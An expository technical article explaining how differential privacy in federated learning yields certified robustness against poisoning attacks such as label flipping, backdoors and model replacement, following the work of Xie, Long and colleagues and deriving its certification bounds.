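# Certified robustness against poisoning in differentially private federated learning

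## Federated learning, poisoning and differential privacy

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate users. Phones, hospitals or banks each train a copy of the model on their own records and send only the resulting changes to a central server, which merges them. Nobody else sees the records, which helps privacy but also makes it easier for a malicious participant to corrupt the model by training on whatever they like. Poisoning means corrupting training data or model updates to change what the trained model does.

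Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the output of a computation. Its purpose is to stop published statistics, and more recently trained models, from exposing individuals, but it also limits the effect of poisoning. If no single user can shift the trained model by much, then no single malicious user can either, and a few malicious users can shift it only by an amount that can be calculated in advance. *Uncovering the Connection Between Differential Privacy and Certified Robustness of Federated Learning* (Xie, Long et al., 2022) turns this observation into two guarantees. Certified prediction is a proof that the model's answer on a given input stays the same under a bounded number of malicious users or poisoned records. Certified attack inefficacy is a proven lower bound on the loss that the attacker is trying to minimize.

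### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google introduced the term "federated learning" and its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phone keyboards and photo apps in mind. The text and photos on people's phones are excellent training data, but people are especially reluctant to have them on a company's server.

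The federated averaging algorithm (FedAvg) runs in rounds. The server sends the current model to a random subset of users. Each selected user trains it on local data with stochastic gradient descent, adjusting the model's parameters slightly after each small batch of examples to reduce the error on that batch. After one or more passes over the data, the user returns the updated model. The server averages the models it receives to produce the new global model, and the next round starts.

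In symbols, suppose the server selects m users in round t. Each selected user i starts from the model wₜ₋₁, trains, and returns the difference Δwᵢ between where it ended and where it began. The server sets

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ + (1/m) · Σ Δwᵢ

where the sum runs over the selected users. This is the version that Xie and colleagues use. McMahan and colleagues instead weight each user by the number of examples that the user holds. The equal weighting is the safer of the two against malicious users, since otherwise a user could gain influence by claiming a larger dataset.

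With long local training, McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer communication rounds than when users sent a gradient after every step. However, the server receives only the result of a computation it cannot check. Averaging does not require knowing which user sent which update, so updates could be sent anonymously, which helps privacy but makes it harder to identify users who send corrupted ones. McMahan and colleagues put corrupted updates outside the scope of their work and noted that users must still place some trust in the server.

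Keeping the records local does not guarantee privacy either. McMahan and colleagues gave the example of a simple text model that represents a message by which words occur in it. The non-zero entries of the user's gradient then reveal exactly which words the user typed. Researchers originally added differential privacy to federated learning because of such leaks, and robustness came later as a by-product.

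### How malicious users poison the model

The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) divides poisoning attacks by goal. Targeted attacks make the model misclassify particular inputs while it performs well on the rest, and untargeted attacks degrade the model as a whole. Some attackers corrupt only the training data and then follow the protocol, while others tamper with the update itself.

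Label flipping is the simplest attack on data. The attacker changes the labels of one class to those of another without altering the examples, for instance by labeling every picture of a bird in the malicious user's dataset "airplane". *FLAegis* (2025) notes that the attacker needs to control only the labels, not the training process.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a fixed pattern, the trigger, to some training examples and gives them all a label of its choice. *GShield* (2025) writes the aim as F(X + Δ) = y, where F is the model, X a clean input, Δ the trigger and y the attacker's label. The model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor.

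Averaging weakens poisoning attacks because honest updates dilute the malicious ones. The 2026 review cites work arguing that attacks with false labels can be substantially ineffective in federated learning for this reason. The experiments in *Federated Art Chase* (2026) support this for label flipping but not for backdoors. They trained an image classifier, whose classes included circles and donuts, for 50 rounds of plain federated averaging. When one malicious client relabelled 31 circles as donuts, 2.2% of all the circles in training, the final model misclassified 0.6% of clean circle images as donuts. When three malicious clients together relabelled 64.3% of the circles, that rate rose only to 12.6%. The same three clients had more success with a backdoor. They put triggers on 6.8% of all training images and achieved a success rate of about 22%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at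 97.3%.

An attacker can overcome the dilution from averaging by scaling up its update, an attack known as model replacement. If an honest participant arrived at a model x, it would send the difference x − wₜ₋₁, and the server would divide it by m. An attacker who wants the global model to become x sends m · (x − wₜ₋₁) instead. After the division, the new global model is x plus the averaged honest updates, which tend to be small late in training. In the handwritten-digit experiments of Xie and colleagues, the server selects 20 of 200 users in each round and the attackers multiply their updates by 50, so each malicious update is weighted by 2.5 instead of 1/20.

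Such large updates are conspicuous, so other attacks calculate how far an update can deviate without being detected. In the "Little Is Enough" attack, which *FLAegis* includes in its tests, the malicious users average their updates and shift every coordinate of the average by a small multiple of the standard deviation to stay below detection thresholds. Xie and colleagues also test an attack that finds its updates by solving an optimisation problem, and a distributed backdoor, in which each malicious user trains on one fragment of the trigger so that no single dataset contains the whole trigger.

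### Differential privacy

A survey technique from the social sciences illustrates differential privacy. Researchers want to know how many people have done something illegal, and ask each respondent to flip a coin in private. On tails, the respondent answers truthfully. On heads, the respondent flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has broken the law then answers "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who has not does so with probability 1/4, so a "yes" doesn't prove that the respondent broke the law. If a share p of the population has broken the law, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, so the researchers can still estimate p from the answers.

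What protects the respondent is the ratio of the two probabilities, which is never more than 3. Differential privacy generalises this. Take a randomised algorithm M, and call two datasets D and D′ adjacent if they differ by one unit. (The unit may be a single record or everything that one user contributes, a choice with large consequences.) The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of adjacent datasets and every set E of possible outputs,

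Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

The coin-flipping survey satisfies this with ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1 and δ = 0. Smaller values mean stronger privacy, and when both are 0 the output does not depend on the data.

δ is an additive slack, and it has to be very small. An algorithm that published one randomly chosen record out of n in full would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, although it would violate someone's privacy. In a poisoning attack, an outcome that could never occur on the honest data may occur with probability up to δ once an attacker changes one unit.

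For a numerical example closer to the subject, let M be a training algorithm with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, and let E be the set of all models that give the attacker's label to one particular image. Suppose that training on honest data produces such a model 2% of the time. If an attacker takes over one unit, the probability is at most e^0.5 × 0.02 + 0.001, or about 3.4%. Since the definition holds with D and D′ swapped, the probability also cannot fall below (0.02 − 0.001)/e^0.5, about 1.2%. (The values are made up for illustration.)

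According to NIST, the US standards institute, differential privacy is a relatively mature technology that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have deployed, but it lacks standards. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's response, with guidance on how to judge claims of differential privacy.

Three properties of the definition carry over into the robustness proofs.

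The post-processing property means that no computation on the output can weaken the guarantee, provided the computation does not use the data again. If f is a function applied to the trained model, then f(model) lies in S exactly when the model lies in the set that f maps into S. The inequality already covers every set of models, so the same guarantee holds for the model's predictions.

Composition describes how privacy loss accumulates when the same data is used repeatedly. If one algorithm is (ε₁, δ₁)-private and another is (ε₂, δ₂)-private, releasing both outputs is (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-private. Federated training uses the data in every round, so privacy loss accumulates over perhaps hundreds of rounds. Simply adding the losses from each round greatly overstates the total. A privacy accountant, a method for tracking the loss over many steps, gives a smaller bound for the same training run.

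Group privacy is what remains of the guarantee when k units change at once, and it follows from applying the inequality k times. Change the units one by one, so that D = D₀, D₁, …, Dₖ = D′ is a chain of datasets in which every neighbouring pair is adjacent. Write pⱼ for the probability that training on Dⱼ gives a model in E. The first two steps give

p₀ ≤ e^ε · p₁ + δ ≤ e^ε · (e^ε · p₂ + δ) + δ = e^(2ε) · p₂ + δ · (1 + e^ε)

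and after k steps

p₀ ≤ e^(kε) · pₖ + δ · (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε))

The bracket is a geometric series with sum (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). An (ε, δ)-private algorithm is therefore (kε, δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1))-private for groups of k. Textbooks often give the second parameter as k · e^((k−1)ε) · δ, which replaces every term of the series with the largest. This is simpler but looser. With ε = 0.5 and k = 4, it gives 17.9δ, while the exact sum gives 9.8δ.

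The guarantee weakens quickly as k grows. In the example above, where the outcome the attacker wants has a 2% chance on honest data, the upper limit on that chance rises to 3.4% with one malicious unit, 5.7% with two, 15.8% with four and 71% with seven. With eight, the limit exceeds 100% and is therefore uninformative.

Group privacy and composition are easy to confuse because, in their basic forms, the first multiplies ε by the number of malicious users and the second multiplies it by the number of training rounds. Privacy accounting gives a much tighter bound than multiplication over many rounds, but an algorithm's final ε and δ alone are not enough to get a similar improvement over many malicious users.

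### Why a limit on influence is a limit on attackers

Differentially private training has to be random, unless it produces the same model from every dataset. If a deterministic algorithm produces different models from two datasets, then changing units one at a time to turn the first dataset into the second must change the model at some step. The datasets before and after that step are adjacent, but one yields a certain model with probability 1 and the other yields it with probability 0, so the inequality fails for every δ below 1.

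In each round of private federated averaging, the server selects participants at random, shortens any update that exceeds a fixed length (clipping), and adds Gaussian noise to the sum of the updates. Because the selection and the noise are random, two training runs on identical data will produce two different models. A private training algorithm therefore turns a dataset into a probability distribution over models, and differential privacy constrains this distribution. To classify a test image, Xie and colleagues average the models' confidence in each class over the distribution and predict the class with the highest average.

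Let D be the dataset if everyone were honest, and D′ the dataset with k units under an attacker's control. The definition of differential privacy covers every pair of datasets, so it covers the worst D′ that an attacker could devise. This holds whether the attacker flips labels, plants a trigger or solves an optimisation problem, and even if the attacker knows the training algorithm, the value of ε and everybody else's data. When the unit is a user, scaling up an update does not help either, because the server clips every update to the same maximum length. The argument requires that the server actually clips the updates and adds the noise, and that the attacker cannot predict that noise.

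Differential privacy limits how much poisoning can change the distribution of trained models, but it doesn't ensure that a model trained on clean data is good. An algorithm that returned a random model without using the data would be perfectly private and immune to poisoning, but useless. Real private training falls between that extreme and ordinary training, since the noise that limits the attacker also limits what the model learns from honest users.

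### Certificates and empirical defences

Most defences against poisoning in federated learning have no proof of robustness. They typically replace the plain average of users' updates with an aggregate that is harder to manipulate, such as the median in each coordinate or an average that leaves out extreme values. In FLTrust, the server computes its own update on a small clean dataset and gives more weight to users whose updates point the same way. In the circle-and-donut experiments of *Federated Art Chase*, FLTrust cut the success rate of the three-client backdoor from about 22% to under 2% and that of label flipping from 12.6% to 0.8%, while accuracy on clean images rose slightly.

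These are good results against the attacks tested, but it is hard to say how well they would hold against others. An attacker who knows the defence can design around it, as "Little Is Enough" does for defences that look for outliers. Xie and colleagues point to several earlier defences that failed in this way against newer, adaptive attacks.

A certificate is a theorem of the form "no attack with at most k malicious users can change this prediction". Its proof does not depend on how the attack works, so no attack invented later can break it unless the proof contains an error or the attacker steps outside the assumptions. It gives no guarantee when there are more than k malicious users. Up to k, it describes the worst case, so actual attacks will usually do less damage than the certificate allows.

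Xie and colleagues compared the averaged predictions of their private models with six robust aggregation rules on CIFAR, a standard set of small photographs. Under strong attacks, the averaged predictions had similar or higher accuracy. The comparison had to be empirical because the six rules have no certificates to compare.

They also state that their certificates still hold when private training is combined with such defences, because post-processing preserves differential privacy. That seems right for a defence applied to the model after noise is added. It is less clear for a rule that decides which raw updates to keep, because that happens before the noise is added and so is not post-processing. Such a rule would need a separate proof that one user cannot influence its decisions by more than the noise was meant to cover.

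### From the workshop paper to CCS 2023

Researchers linked differential privacy to robustness before they applied the link to federated learning. In 2019 Lecuyer and colleagues used differential privacy to certify image classifiers against small changes to the test image, treating pixels the way differential privacy usually treats individuals. That year Ma, Zhu and Hsu showed that private learners trained on a single central dataset resist poisoning, and derived a lower bound on the attacker's cost function. Others found that clipping and noise weakened backdoors in federated learning, but did not prove it.

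*Certified Robustness for Free in Differentially Private Federated Learning*, by Xie, Long and colleagues, combined these lines of work at a NeurIPS workshop in 2021. "For free" meant that an operator who already trains privately need not change the training to obtain the guarantee. Computing the guarantee does take extra work, since the averages it uses came from 1,000 separately trained models. The workshop paper already contained the main theorems, along with experiments on the image dataset CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST.

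A longer preprint followed in September 2022. It dropped "for free" from the title, added experiments on the sentiment of tweets, and switched to a tighter privacy accountant. After two revisions it became *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, which appeared at the security conference ACM CCS in 2023. By then the authors had renamed one of their two criteria from "certified attack cost" to "certified attack inefficacy". The new name is clumsier but more accurate, since the quantity measures how badly an attack works, not the resources the attacker uses.

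The main empirical finding also became more definite. In the workshop paper, the authors reported that stronger privacy always improved the certified attack cost, while certified prediction "may exhibit tradeoffs". In the CCS version, they conclude that certified prediction is best when privacy is balanced against the accuracy lost to noise.

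## User-level and instance-level privacy

Xie and colleagues work with two units of privacy in federated learning, the user and the record. Two datasets are adjacent at the user level if they differ in the data of one user, however many records that user holds. They are adjacent at the instance level if they differ in a single training record, whoever holds it. Both levels use the same (ε, δ) inequality but apply it to different pairs of datasets.

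User-level privacy suits networks of phones, where many people each hold a little data and the aim is to hide everything about a person. Instance-level privacy suits a few hospitals or banks that train a model together. A hospital's participation can be public, but each patient's record should stay hidden. For robustness, the choice depends on whether the attacker controls whole users, for example by running fake accounts, or only records, for example by slipping mislabelled scans into an honest hospital's archive.

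### Clipping and noise on the server

*Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) added user-level privacy to federated averaging. Xie and colleagues call their version UserDP-FedAvg. User selection and local training work as in ordinary federated averaging, with no noise added at either step. Each round samples m of the N users, so the sampling probability is q = m/N.

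The server then shrinks any update Δwᵢ longer than the clipping threshold S to length S, keeping its direction. Finally, it adds up the clipped updates, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σS to every coordinate of the sum, and divides by m.

In symbols,

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ + (1/m) · (Σ Clip(Δwᵢ, S) + N(0, σ²S²))

where Clip(Δ, S) = Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖/S).

After clipping, one user's presence can move the sum by at most S in any direction. The noise in that direction has standard deviation σS, so the user's influence on the round is at most 1/σ standard deviations. In one experiment, where the model distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, S is 0.7 and σ is 1.8. The noise therefore has a standard deviation of 1.26, and a user can shift the sum by at most a little over half of that.

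The privacy accountant needs only σ, q, the number of rounds and a choice of δ. With 20 of 200 users per round, three rounds and δ = 0.0029, it returns ε = 0.6298. The resulting models classify 97.4% of test images correctly on average, against 99.7% without noise or clipping. (The δ is rather large, more than half of the 0.005 at which an algorithm could publish one random user's data in full.)

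The noise added to the sum doesn't depend on m, so dividing by a larger m leaves less noise in the new model. In the example, dividing by 20 leaves noise of 0.063 in each coordinate, and with 2,000 users per round and the same σ it would be 0.00063. This is why McMahan, Ramage and colleagues could train language models privately with almost no loss of accuracy. They had enough users to make the rounds large, though larger rounds required more computation.

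The server has to set S without looking at the updates. Xie and colleagues also test a variant in which the server sets S to the median length of the updates it has just received, so the operator doesn't have to guess. They say in a footnote that the median leaks some information about the users, which makes the certificates less rigorous too. They consider the leak small but give no bound for it, so strictly speaking the median variant has no certificate.

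### One noisy step per round

For instance-level privacy, the users clip the gradients and add the noise themselves, because only they can see individual records. *Dopamine* (Malekzadeh, Hasircioglu and colleagues, 2021) was the first such system. It trained a classifier for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, on 2,931 photographs of retinas divided among ten simulated hospitals. In each round, every hospital draws a random batch of its records and computes a gradient for each one. It clips each gradient to a fixed length, sums the results, adds noise and takes a single training step.

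Their design encrypts the individual updates so that the server learns only their total, though the experiments did not yet include the encryption. Since nobody sees an individual hospital's update, only the total needs enough noise, and each of K hospitals can add just 1/K of the required variance.

InsDP-FedSGD, by Xie and colleagues, keeps the single local step but lets the server pick m of N users in each round. Each selected user i draws a batch of L records and adds noise at the full level σ:

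wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − (1/m) · Σᵢ (η/L) · (Σⱼ Clip(gⱼ, S) + N(0, σ²S²))

Here gⱼ is the gradient for record j, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

The accountant needs a noise level and a sampling probability for a single record. The noise level is the standard deviation of the total noise divided by the largest effect one record can have on the new global model. Adding or removing one record changes that model by at most ηS/(Lm). Each of the m users draws noise independently, and each draw contributes a standard deviation of ησS/(Lm) to the global model. Because the variances of independent draws add up, the total noise has a standard deviation √m times as large, which gives a noise level of σ√m. The noise from all m users therefore protects each record, although the record appears in only one user's batch.

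A record takes part in a round only if the server picks its user, with probability q, and the user then picks the record, with probability p, so the record's sampling probability is pq. Random sampling strengthens privacy because a record cannot affect the rounds it misses, and an outsider doesn't know which rounds those are.

To show the gain from user sampling, Xie and colleagues calculated ε over 200 rounds with σ = 3, p = 0.4 and 10 of 30 users per round. Their accounting gives ε = 0.87 at round 200, while Dopamine's gives 2.70. Both use the same type of accountant, so the difference comes from the sampling probability, which is pq ≈ 0.13 for Xie and colleagues and p = 0.4 for Dopamine. When each round reveals little, ε grows roughly in proportion to the sampling probability, so the threefold difference in probability is close to the 3.1-fold difference in ε.

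Xie and colleagues write that Dopamine "neglects" the benefit of user sampling. This is a little unfair, because every hospital joins every round in the protocol of Malekzadeh and colleagues, so there is no user sampling to account for. The 2.70 is what Dopamine's accounting would give for a protocol other than its own.

The 0.87 also looks too low. Xie and colleagues account for sampling with a theorem from *Subsampled Rényi Differential Privacy and Analytical Moments Accountant* (2018), which covers drawing a random subset of the records. But in InsDP-FedSGD, a user's records can enter a round only when the server picks that user, so those records are not sampled independently.

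Suppose a user's other records all push the model in the same direction. A batch of 50 can then shift the sum of gradients by 50S, while the combined noise has a standard deviation of 3√10 · S, about 9.5S. Anyone who sees the new model can tell whether this user took part, so the server's random choice of users no longer helps hide the record, and only the user's own choice of batch still hides it. This dataset is extreme, but differential privacy has to hold for every dataset.

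A safer calculation counts only the rounds the user takes part in, about 67 of the 200, each with sampling probability 0.4. Since ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, this gives ε of about 2.70/√3 ≈ 1.6. User sampling still helps, but less than the published comparison suggests. None of the paper's certificates depend on this, because the instance-level robustness experiments use a different algorithm.

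### Many noisy steps per round

Taking only one local step per round requires a lot of communication. Malekzadeh and colleagues saw accuracy rise by about 3% when hospitals took more than one step, but they had no privacy analysis for that case. They also criticised an earlier scheme that let each party take perhaps 100 steps between exchanges. Privacy accounting methods assume that all the required noise has been added before the data is used again. If each hospital adds only its share of the noise, its second local step starts from a model with too little noise.

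InsDP-FedAvg avoids this problem by adding the full noise at every local step. Each selected user takes V steps of private gradient descent, clipping each record's gradient to length S and adding noise at level σ. The user also tracks its cumulative privacy loss, εᵢ, which stays the same in rounds when the server doesn't select that user. The server averages the updates without adding noise. Xie and colleagues show that the global model is instance-level private with ε equal to the largest εᵢ of any user.

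The instance-level privacy loss is the maximum of the users' local losses, rather than their sum, because of parallel composition. Suppose one record changes, and it belongs to user j. In the first round, only j's update has a different distribution, and j's local privacy accounting bounds the difference. From the second round on, the other users receive a global model that reflects j's data, so their updates may change too. But they learn about the record only through updates that j has already made private, and post-processing cannot weaken that guarantee. The total loss is therefore the loss accumulated over j's own steps. Since the changed record could belong to any user, the guarantee has to use the largest local loss.

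The drawback is that a record's privacy guarantee does not count the noise added by other users. The accountant uses σ here, whereas for InsDP-FedSGD it uses σ√m. Malekzadeh and colleagues had tried much the same approach as a baseline, with each hospital running private training on its own. They found that with 293 images per hospital, the noise needed to match the privacy of centralised training made learning impossible.

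Xie and colleagues had more success, on an easier task and with more data per user. They trained a model to tell airplanes from birds in small photographs. Each of ten users held about 1,000 pictures and took 100 local steps in a single round. With σ = 4, they got ε = 0.6546 and 81.4% accuracy, compared with 91.2% without noise or clipping. They had already trained the model non-privately on other photographs, which also helped.

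### Who has to be honest

The user-level guarantee requires a trustworthy server and an attacker who controls neither the server nor the training of honest users. The guarantee holds whatever malicious users send, even a vector not produced by training, because it requires only that their updates be clipped.

The server has to see users' updates to clip them, so the guarantee gives users no privacy from the server itself. Xie and colleagues list this as a limitation and leave the alternative, in which each user clips and adds noise before sending anything, to future work. Trusting the server is a smaller concession for robustness alone than for privacy, because a dishonest server could replace the model outright regardless of any limits on users.

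Instance-level privacy requires every user, including the attacker, to run the private training code as written, even if the attacker's data is poisoned. In InsDP-FedSGD and InsDP-FedAvg, the server does not clip updates, so a user who skipped the clipping could send an update of any size. The attacker must also choose its batches at random, because putting its poisoned records into every batch would make the sampling probability in the privacy accounting wrong.

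Xie and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that devices in federated learning often run a fixed program that fetches the data and computes the update without the owner's involvement. That is reasonable if the attacker can feed bad data to an app but cannot modify it, and much less reasonable if the attacker owns the machine. The instance-level guarantee makes most sense for honest organisations whose data may be contaminated.

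Malekzadeh and colleagues also assume that the hospitals are neither malicious nor colluding. Each hospital knows its own share of the noise and can subtract it from the result, which weakens the privacy guarantee towards that hospital. With K hospitals, ε grows by a factor of √(K/(K−1)), or about 5% for ten hospitals. Colluding hospitals could subtract all of their shares. The encryption in Dopamine's design would also prevent the server from clipping individual updates, as UserDP-FedAvg requires, because the server would see only their total.

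### Converting one guarantee into the other

If user-level adjacency means replacing one user's data with other data, an algorithm with user-level (ε, δ)-privacy also has instance-level privacy with the same ε and δ. This is because two datasets that differ in one record differ only in the data of the user who holds that record, so the user-level inequality applies to them.

Converting an instance-level guarantee to a user-level one weakens it greatly. Replacing the data of a user with n records means changing n records, so the only general method is group privacy, which multiplies ε by n and increases δ even faster. In the airplane-and-bird experiment, ε is 0.6546 per record and each user holds about 1,000 records, so the user-level ε would be around 650. The resulting bound would be vacuous because it would let probabilities grow by a factor of e^650.

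The same ε gives different robustness guarantees at the user and instance levels. A user-level certificate against three malicious users holds however many of their records they poison, whereas an instance-level certificate against three poisoned records does not cover even a single user who poisons four. At equal ε and δ, the user-level guarantee is always stronger, but hiding everything a user contributes requires clipping and noise that can greatly reduce accuracy.

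### When a malicious user replaces an honest one

Two datasets can "differ in one user" in two ways. Under add-or-remove adjacency, one dataset contains a user that the other lacks. Under replacement adjacency, both contain the same number of users, but one user's data are different. The choice makes a difference of a factor of two for poisoning, although *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) remarks that work on differential privacy often glosses over it because it often makes no difference.

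Xie and colleagues describe an attack in which k of the N users are malicious and replace their data, while the other N − k keep theirs. Each malicious user contributes a clipped update v′ to the sum instead of the honest clipped update v. Both updates have length at most S, so one replacement can move the sum by up to 2S when v and v′ point in opposite directions. Adding or removing a user moves it by at most S. In UserDP-FedAvg the noise is σS, and the paper gives the largest possible effect of one user as S, which fits add-or-remove adjacency but not replacement.

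The published values of ε settle which of the two the accounting supports. *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism* (2019) analyses the case in which each user joins a round independently with probability q, under add-or-remove adjacency. It uses Rényi differential privacy, a variant of the definition that is easier to add up over many rounds and that has an extra parameter α. Combined with the standard conversion back to ordinary differential privacy, the result for T rounds and whole-number α is

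ε = [T · ln Σⱼ C(α, j) · (1−q)^(α−j) · q^j · e^(j(j−1)/(2σ²)) + ln(1/δ)] / (α−1)

where j runs from 0 to α, C(α, j) is the binomial coefficient, and one is free to choose the α that gives the smallest ε.

The digit experiments use q = 0.1, T = 3 and δ = 0.0029. The formula gives ε = 1.8504 for σ = 1, where the best α is 5, and ε = 0.6298 for σ = 1.8, where the best α is 13. Both match the values reported by Xie and colleagues to all four decimal places, so their ε is an add-or-remove ε, although their attacker replaces users.

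By group privacy, an algorithm that is (ε, δ)-private under add-or-remove adjacency is (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ)-private under replacement, because a replacement is one removal followed by one addition. For the model with ε = 0.6298, this gives ε ≈ 1.26 and δ ≈ 0.0083 against one replaced user.

Likewise, k malicious users count as 2k changes, so a proof that covers fewer than K changes covers fewer than K/2 malicious users. Xie and colleagues report that this model can certify some predictions up to K ≈ 4. Under their description of the attack, K should be about 2, which protects against only one malicious user because the number must stay below K. Their theorems are correct if ε and k refer to the same kind of change. The error is combining an ε for one adjacency relation with an attack described by the other.

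The conversion from user-level to instance-level privacy needs the same correction, because altering one record changes a user's contribution but doesn't add or remove a user. A user-level guarantee at the published ε therefore implies instance-level privacy at 2ε, not ε.

There are ways to lose less than half. *Beyond Membership* (2025) notes that the group-privacy bound for replacement is valid but loose, and recommends computing the guarantee for replacement directly where the training algorithm allows it. An operator could instead roughly double the noise to match the larger shift, but the digit classifier would lose too much accuracy. Doubling its noise would raise σ from 1.8 to 3.6, and its accuracy is already down to 72.8% at σ = 3.

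Making a different claim can also preserve the full K. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) describes a third relation, zero-out adjacency, in which one contribution becomes zero and the size of the dataset stays the same. If we compare the poisoned training run with one in which the malicious users contributed nothing, each of them counts as a single change. The certificate then means that the prediction is the same as if those users had stayed away, but not that it is the same as if they had trained honestly. This seems the better comparison for fake accounts, which would have had no honest data to supply.

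A smaller mismatch is that the formula that reproduces the published ε assumes the server selects each user independently, but UserDP-FedAvg picks exactly m users. When the number is fixed, a user who joins takes another user's place, so the sum changes by the difference between their two updates. *Tighter Privacy Analysis for Truncated Poisson Sampling* (2025) finds the same effect for records when batch size is capped. Once the batch is full, the possible effect of one record doubles.

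There is also no simple conversion from one sampling scheme to the other. *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (2024) reports that their privacy guarantees can differ by more than the small constant that separates replacement adjacency from add-or-remove adjacency. *Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent with Fixed-Size Minibatches* (2024) derives bounds for fixed-size sampling under both adjacency relations, and the bounds for replacement are considerably more complicated. The easiest remedy is to change the algorithm to fit the accounting. The server can toss a biased coin for each user to decide who participates, and still divide by m even though the number of participants will vary around m.

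The number of changes per poisoned record depends on the attack. Under add-or-remove adjacency, flipping the label of an existing image counts as two changes, because it removes one record and adds another. Adding an image with a trigger counts as one change if the user samples each record independently.

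## Certified prediction

Differentially private training is random, so the same data can produce many different models, and no theorem can guarantee what any one of them will predict. Xie and colleagues therefore prove their guarantee for the average prediction over all the models that training might produce.

### Expected confidence

On an input x, a classifier gives each class a confidence between 0 and 1, and the confidences add up to 1. The confidence that a model with parameters θ gives to class c is f_c(θ, x). The expected confidence F_c is the average of f_c(θ, x) over the randomness of training. The averaged prediction is the class with the highest expected confidence. When everyone is honest, A is the averaged prediction and B is the runner-up, with expected confidences F_A and F_B.

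A certified prediction is a proof that the averaged prediction on x is still A after fewer than K changes to the training data. F_A and F_B depend on the input, so each test image has its own K, which for some images is too small to be useful. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) introduced the word "pointwise" for such certificates.

### The condition for one change

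Differential privacy limits probabilities, but F is an average, so the proof starts by writing the average in terms of probabilities. For any random score f between 0 and 1,

average of f = ∫₀¹ Pr[f > a] da

For example, a score that is 0.2 half of the time and 0.8 the other half exceeds every threshold a below 0.2 with probability 1, and every threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 with probability 1/2. The integral of this probability over a is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, which is the average score.

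For each threshold a, the models that give class c a confidence above a form a set, and the privacy inequality holds for every set of models. Let D and D′ be adjacent datasets and M the training algorithm. Then

F_c(D) = ∫₀¹ Pr[f_c(M(D), x) > a] da ≤ ∫₀¹ (e^ε · Pr[f_c(M(D′), x) > a] + δ) da = e^ε · F_c(D′) + δ

So one change to the data moves an expected confidence no further than it could move a probability.

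Applying this to class A and rearranging gives a floor under its confidence after the change:

F_A(D′) ≥ (F_A − δ) / e^ε

Applying it to class B with D and D′ swapped gives a ceiling:

F_B(D′) ≤ e^ε · F_B + δ

The other classes start no higher than B, so the same ceiling holds for them. The prediction stays at A if the floor is above the ceiling, and multiplying out gives the condition

F_A > e^(2ε) · F_B + (1 + e^ε) · δ

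The exponent is 2ε because A may fall by a factor of e^ε while B rises by the same factor.

For the digit classifier with ε = 0.6298 and δ = 0.0029, the condition is F_A > 3.52 · F_B + 0.0083. The model has only two classes, so F_B = 1 − F_A, and a prediction needs an expected confidence above 78.1% to be certified against one change. Weaker privacy makes the condition harder to meet. At the same δ, even a prediction with F_A = 0.99 and F_B = 0.01 cannot be certified once ε exceeds about 2.28. Xie and colleagues point out that stronger privacy also has a drawback, since the extra noise brings F_A and F_B closer together.

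In the proof, δ is a margin that F_A has to exceed. If F_A exceeds it, the conclusion holds with certainty, so δ is not the probability that the certificate fails. The only failure probability comes from estimating F_A and F_B from a finite number of trained models.

### PixelDP

This argument predates its use in federated learning. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) proves the same condition for attacks on test images, with pixels in place of individuals. Its system, PixelDP, adds noise to the image or to an early layer of the network, so that a small change to the pixels can only slightly change the distribution of the network's outputs. Lecuyer and colleagues called the bound on expectations "rather obvious but not previously enunciated". Xie and colleagues present their one-user theorem as a generalisation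 of this analysis.

The algebra of the theorem is the same for users as for pixels, but the average takes much more computation to estimate. PixelDP trains one network and runs it repeatedly on the same image with fresh noise, and a few hundred runs are enough to certify most of the predictions that can be certified. When the noise is added during training instead, each new draw requires training another model.

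The two methods also treat larger attacks differently. PixelDP adds its noise once, from a known distribution, so it can recompute the privacy parameters for a larger attack directly. With Gaussian noise, doubling the size of the attack doubles ε and leaves δ unchanged (the formula is valid up to ε = 1). Xie and colleagues wanted a certificate that holds for any private training algorithm, so their proof uses only the final ε and δ. For several malicious users, it therefore has to rely on group privacy, which increases δ as well as ε.

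### From one change to K

For k changes, group privacy replaces ε by kε and δ by

δₖ = δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

The integral argument works as before, and the condition becomes

F_A > e^(2kε) · F_B + (1 + e^(kε)) · δₖ

Since (1 + e^(kε)) · (e^(kε) − 1) = e^(2kε) − 1, the last term equals δ · (e^(2kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). Multiplying both sides by e^ε − 1 and collecting the terms with e^(2kε) gives

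F_A · (e^ε − 1) + δ > e^(2kε) · (F_B · (e^ε − 1) + δ)

Now k appears in only one place, and taking logarithms shows that the condition holds exactly when k < K, where

K = (1/2ε) · ln[ (F_A · (e^ε − 1) + δ) / (F_B · (e^ε − 1) + δ) ]

K is usually not a whole number. A K of 3.4 covers up to three changes, and a K of 1 or less covers none.

With δ = 0, the formula reduces to ln(F_A/F_B)/(2ε). K then depends on the two confidences only through their ratio, and it grows slowly with that ratio. At ε = 0.6298, the ratio has to grow by a factor of 3.5 to raise K by one change.

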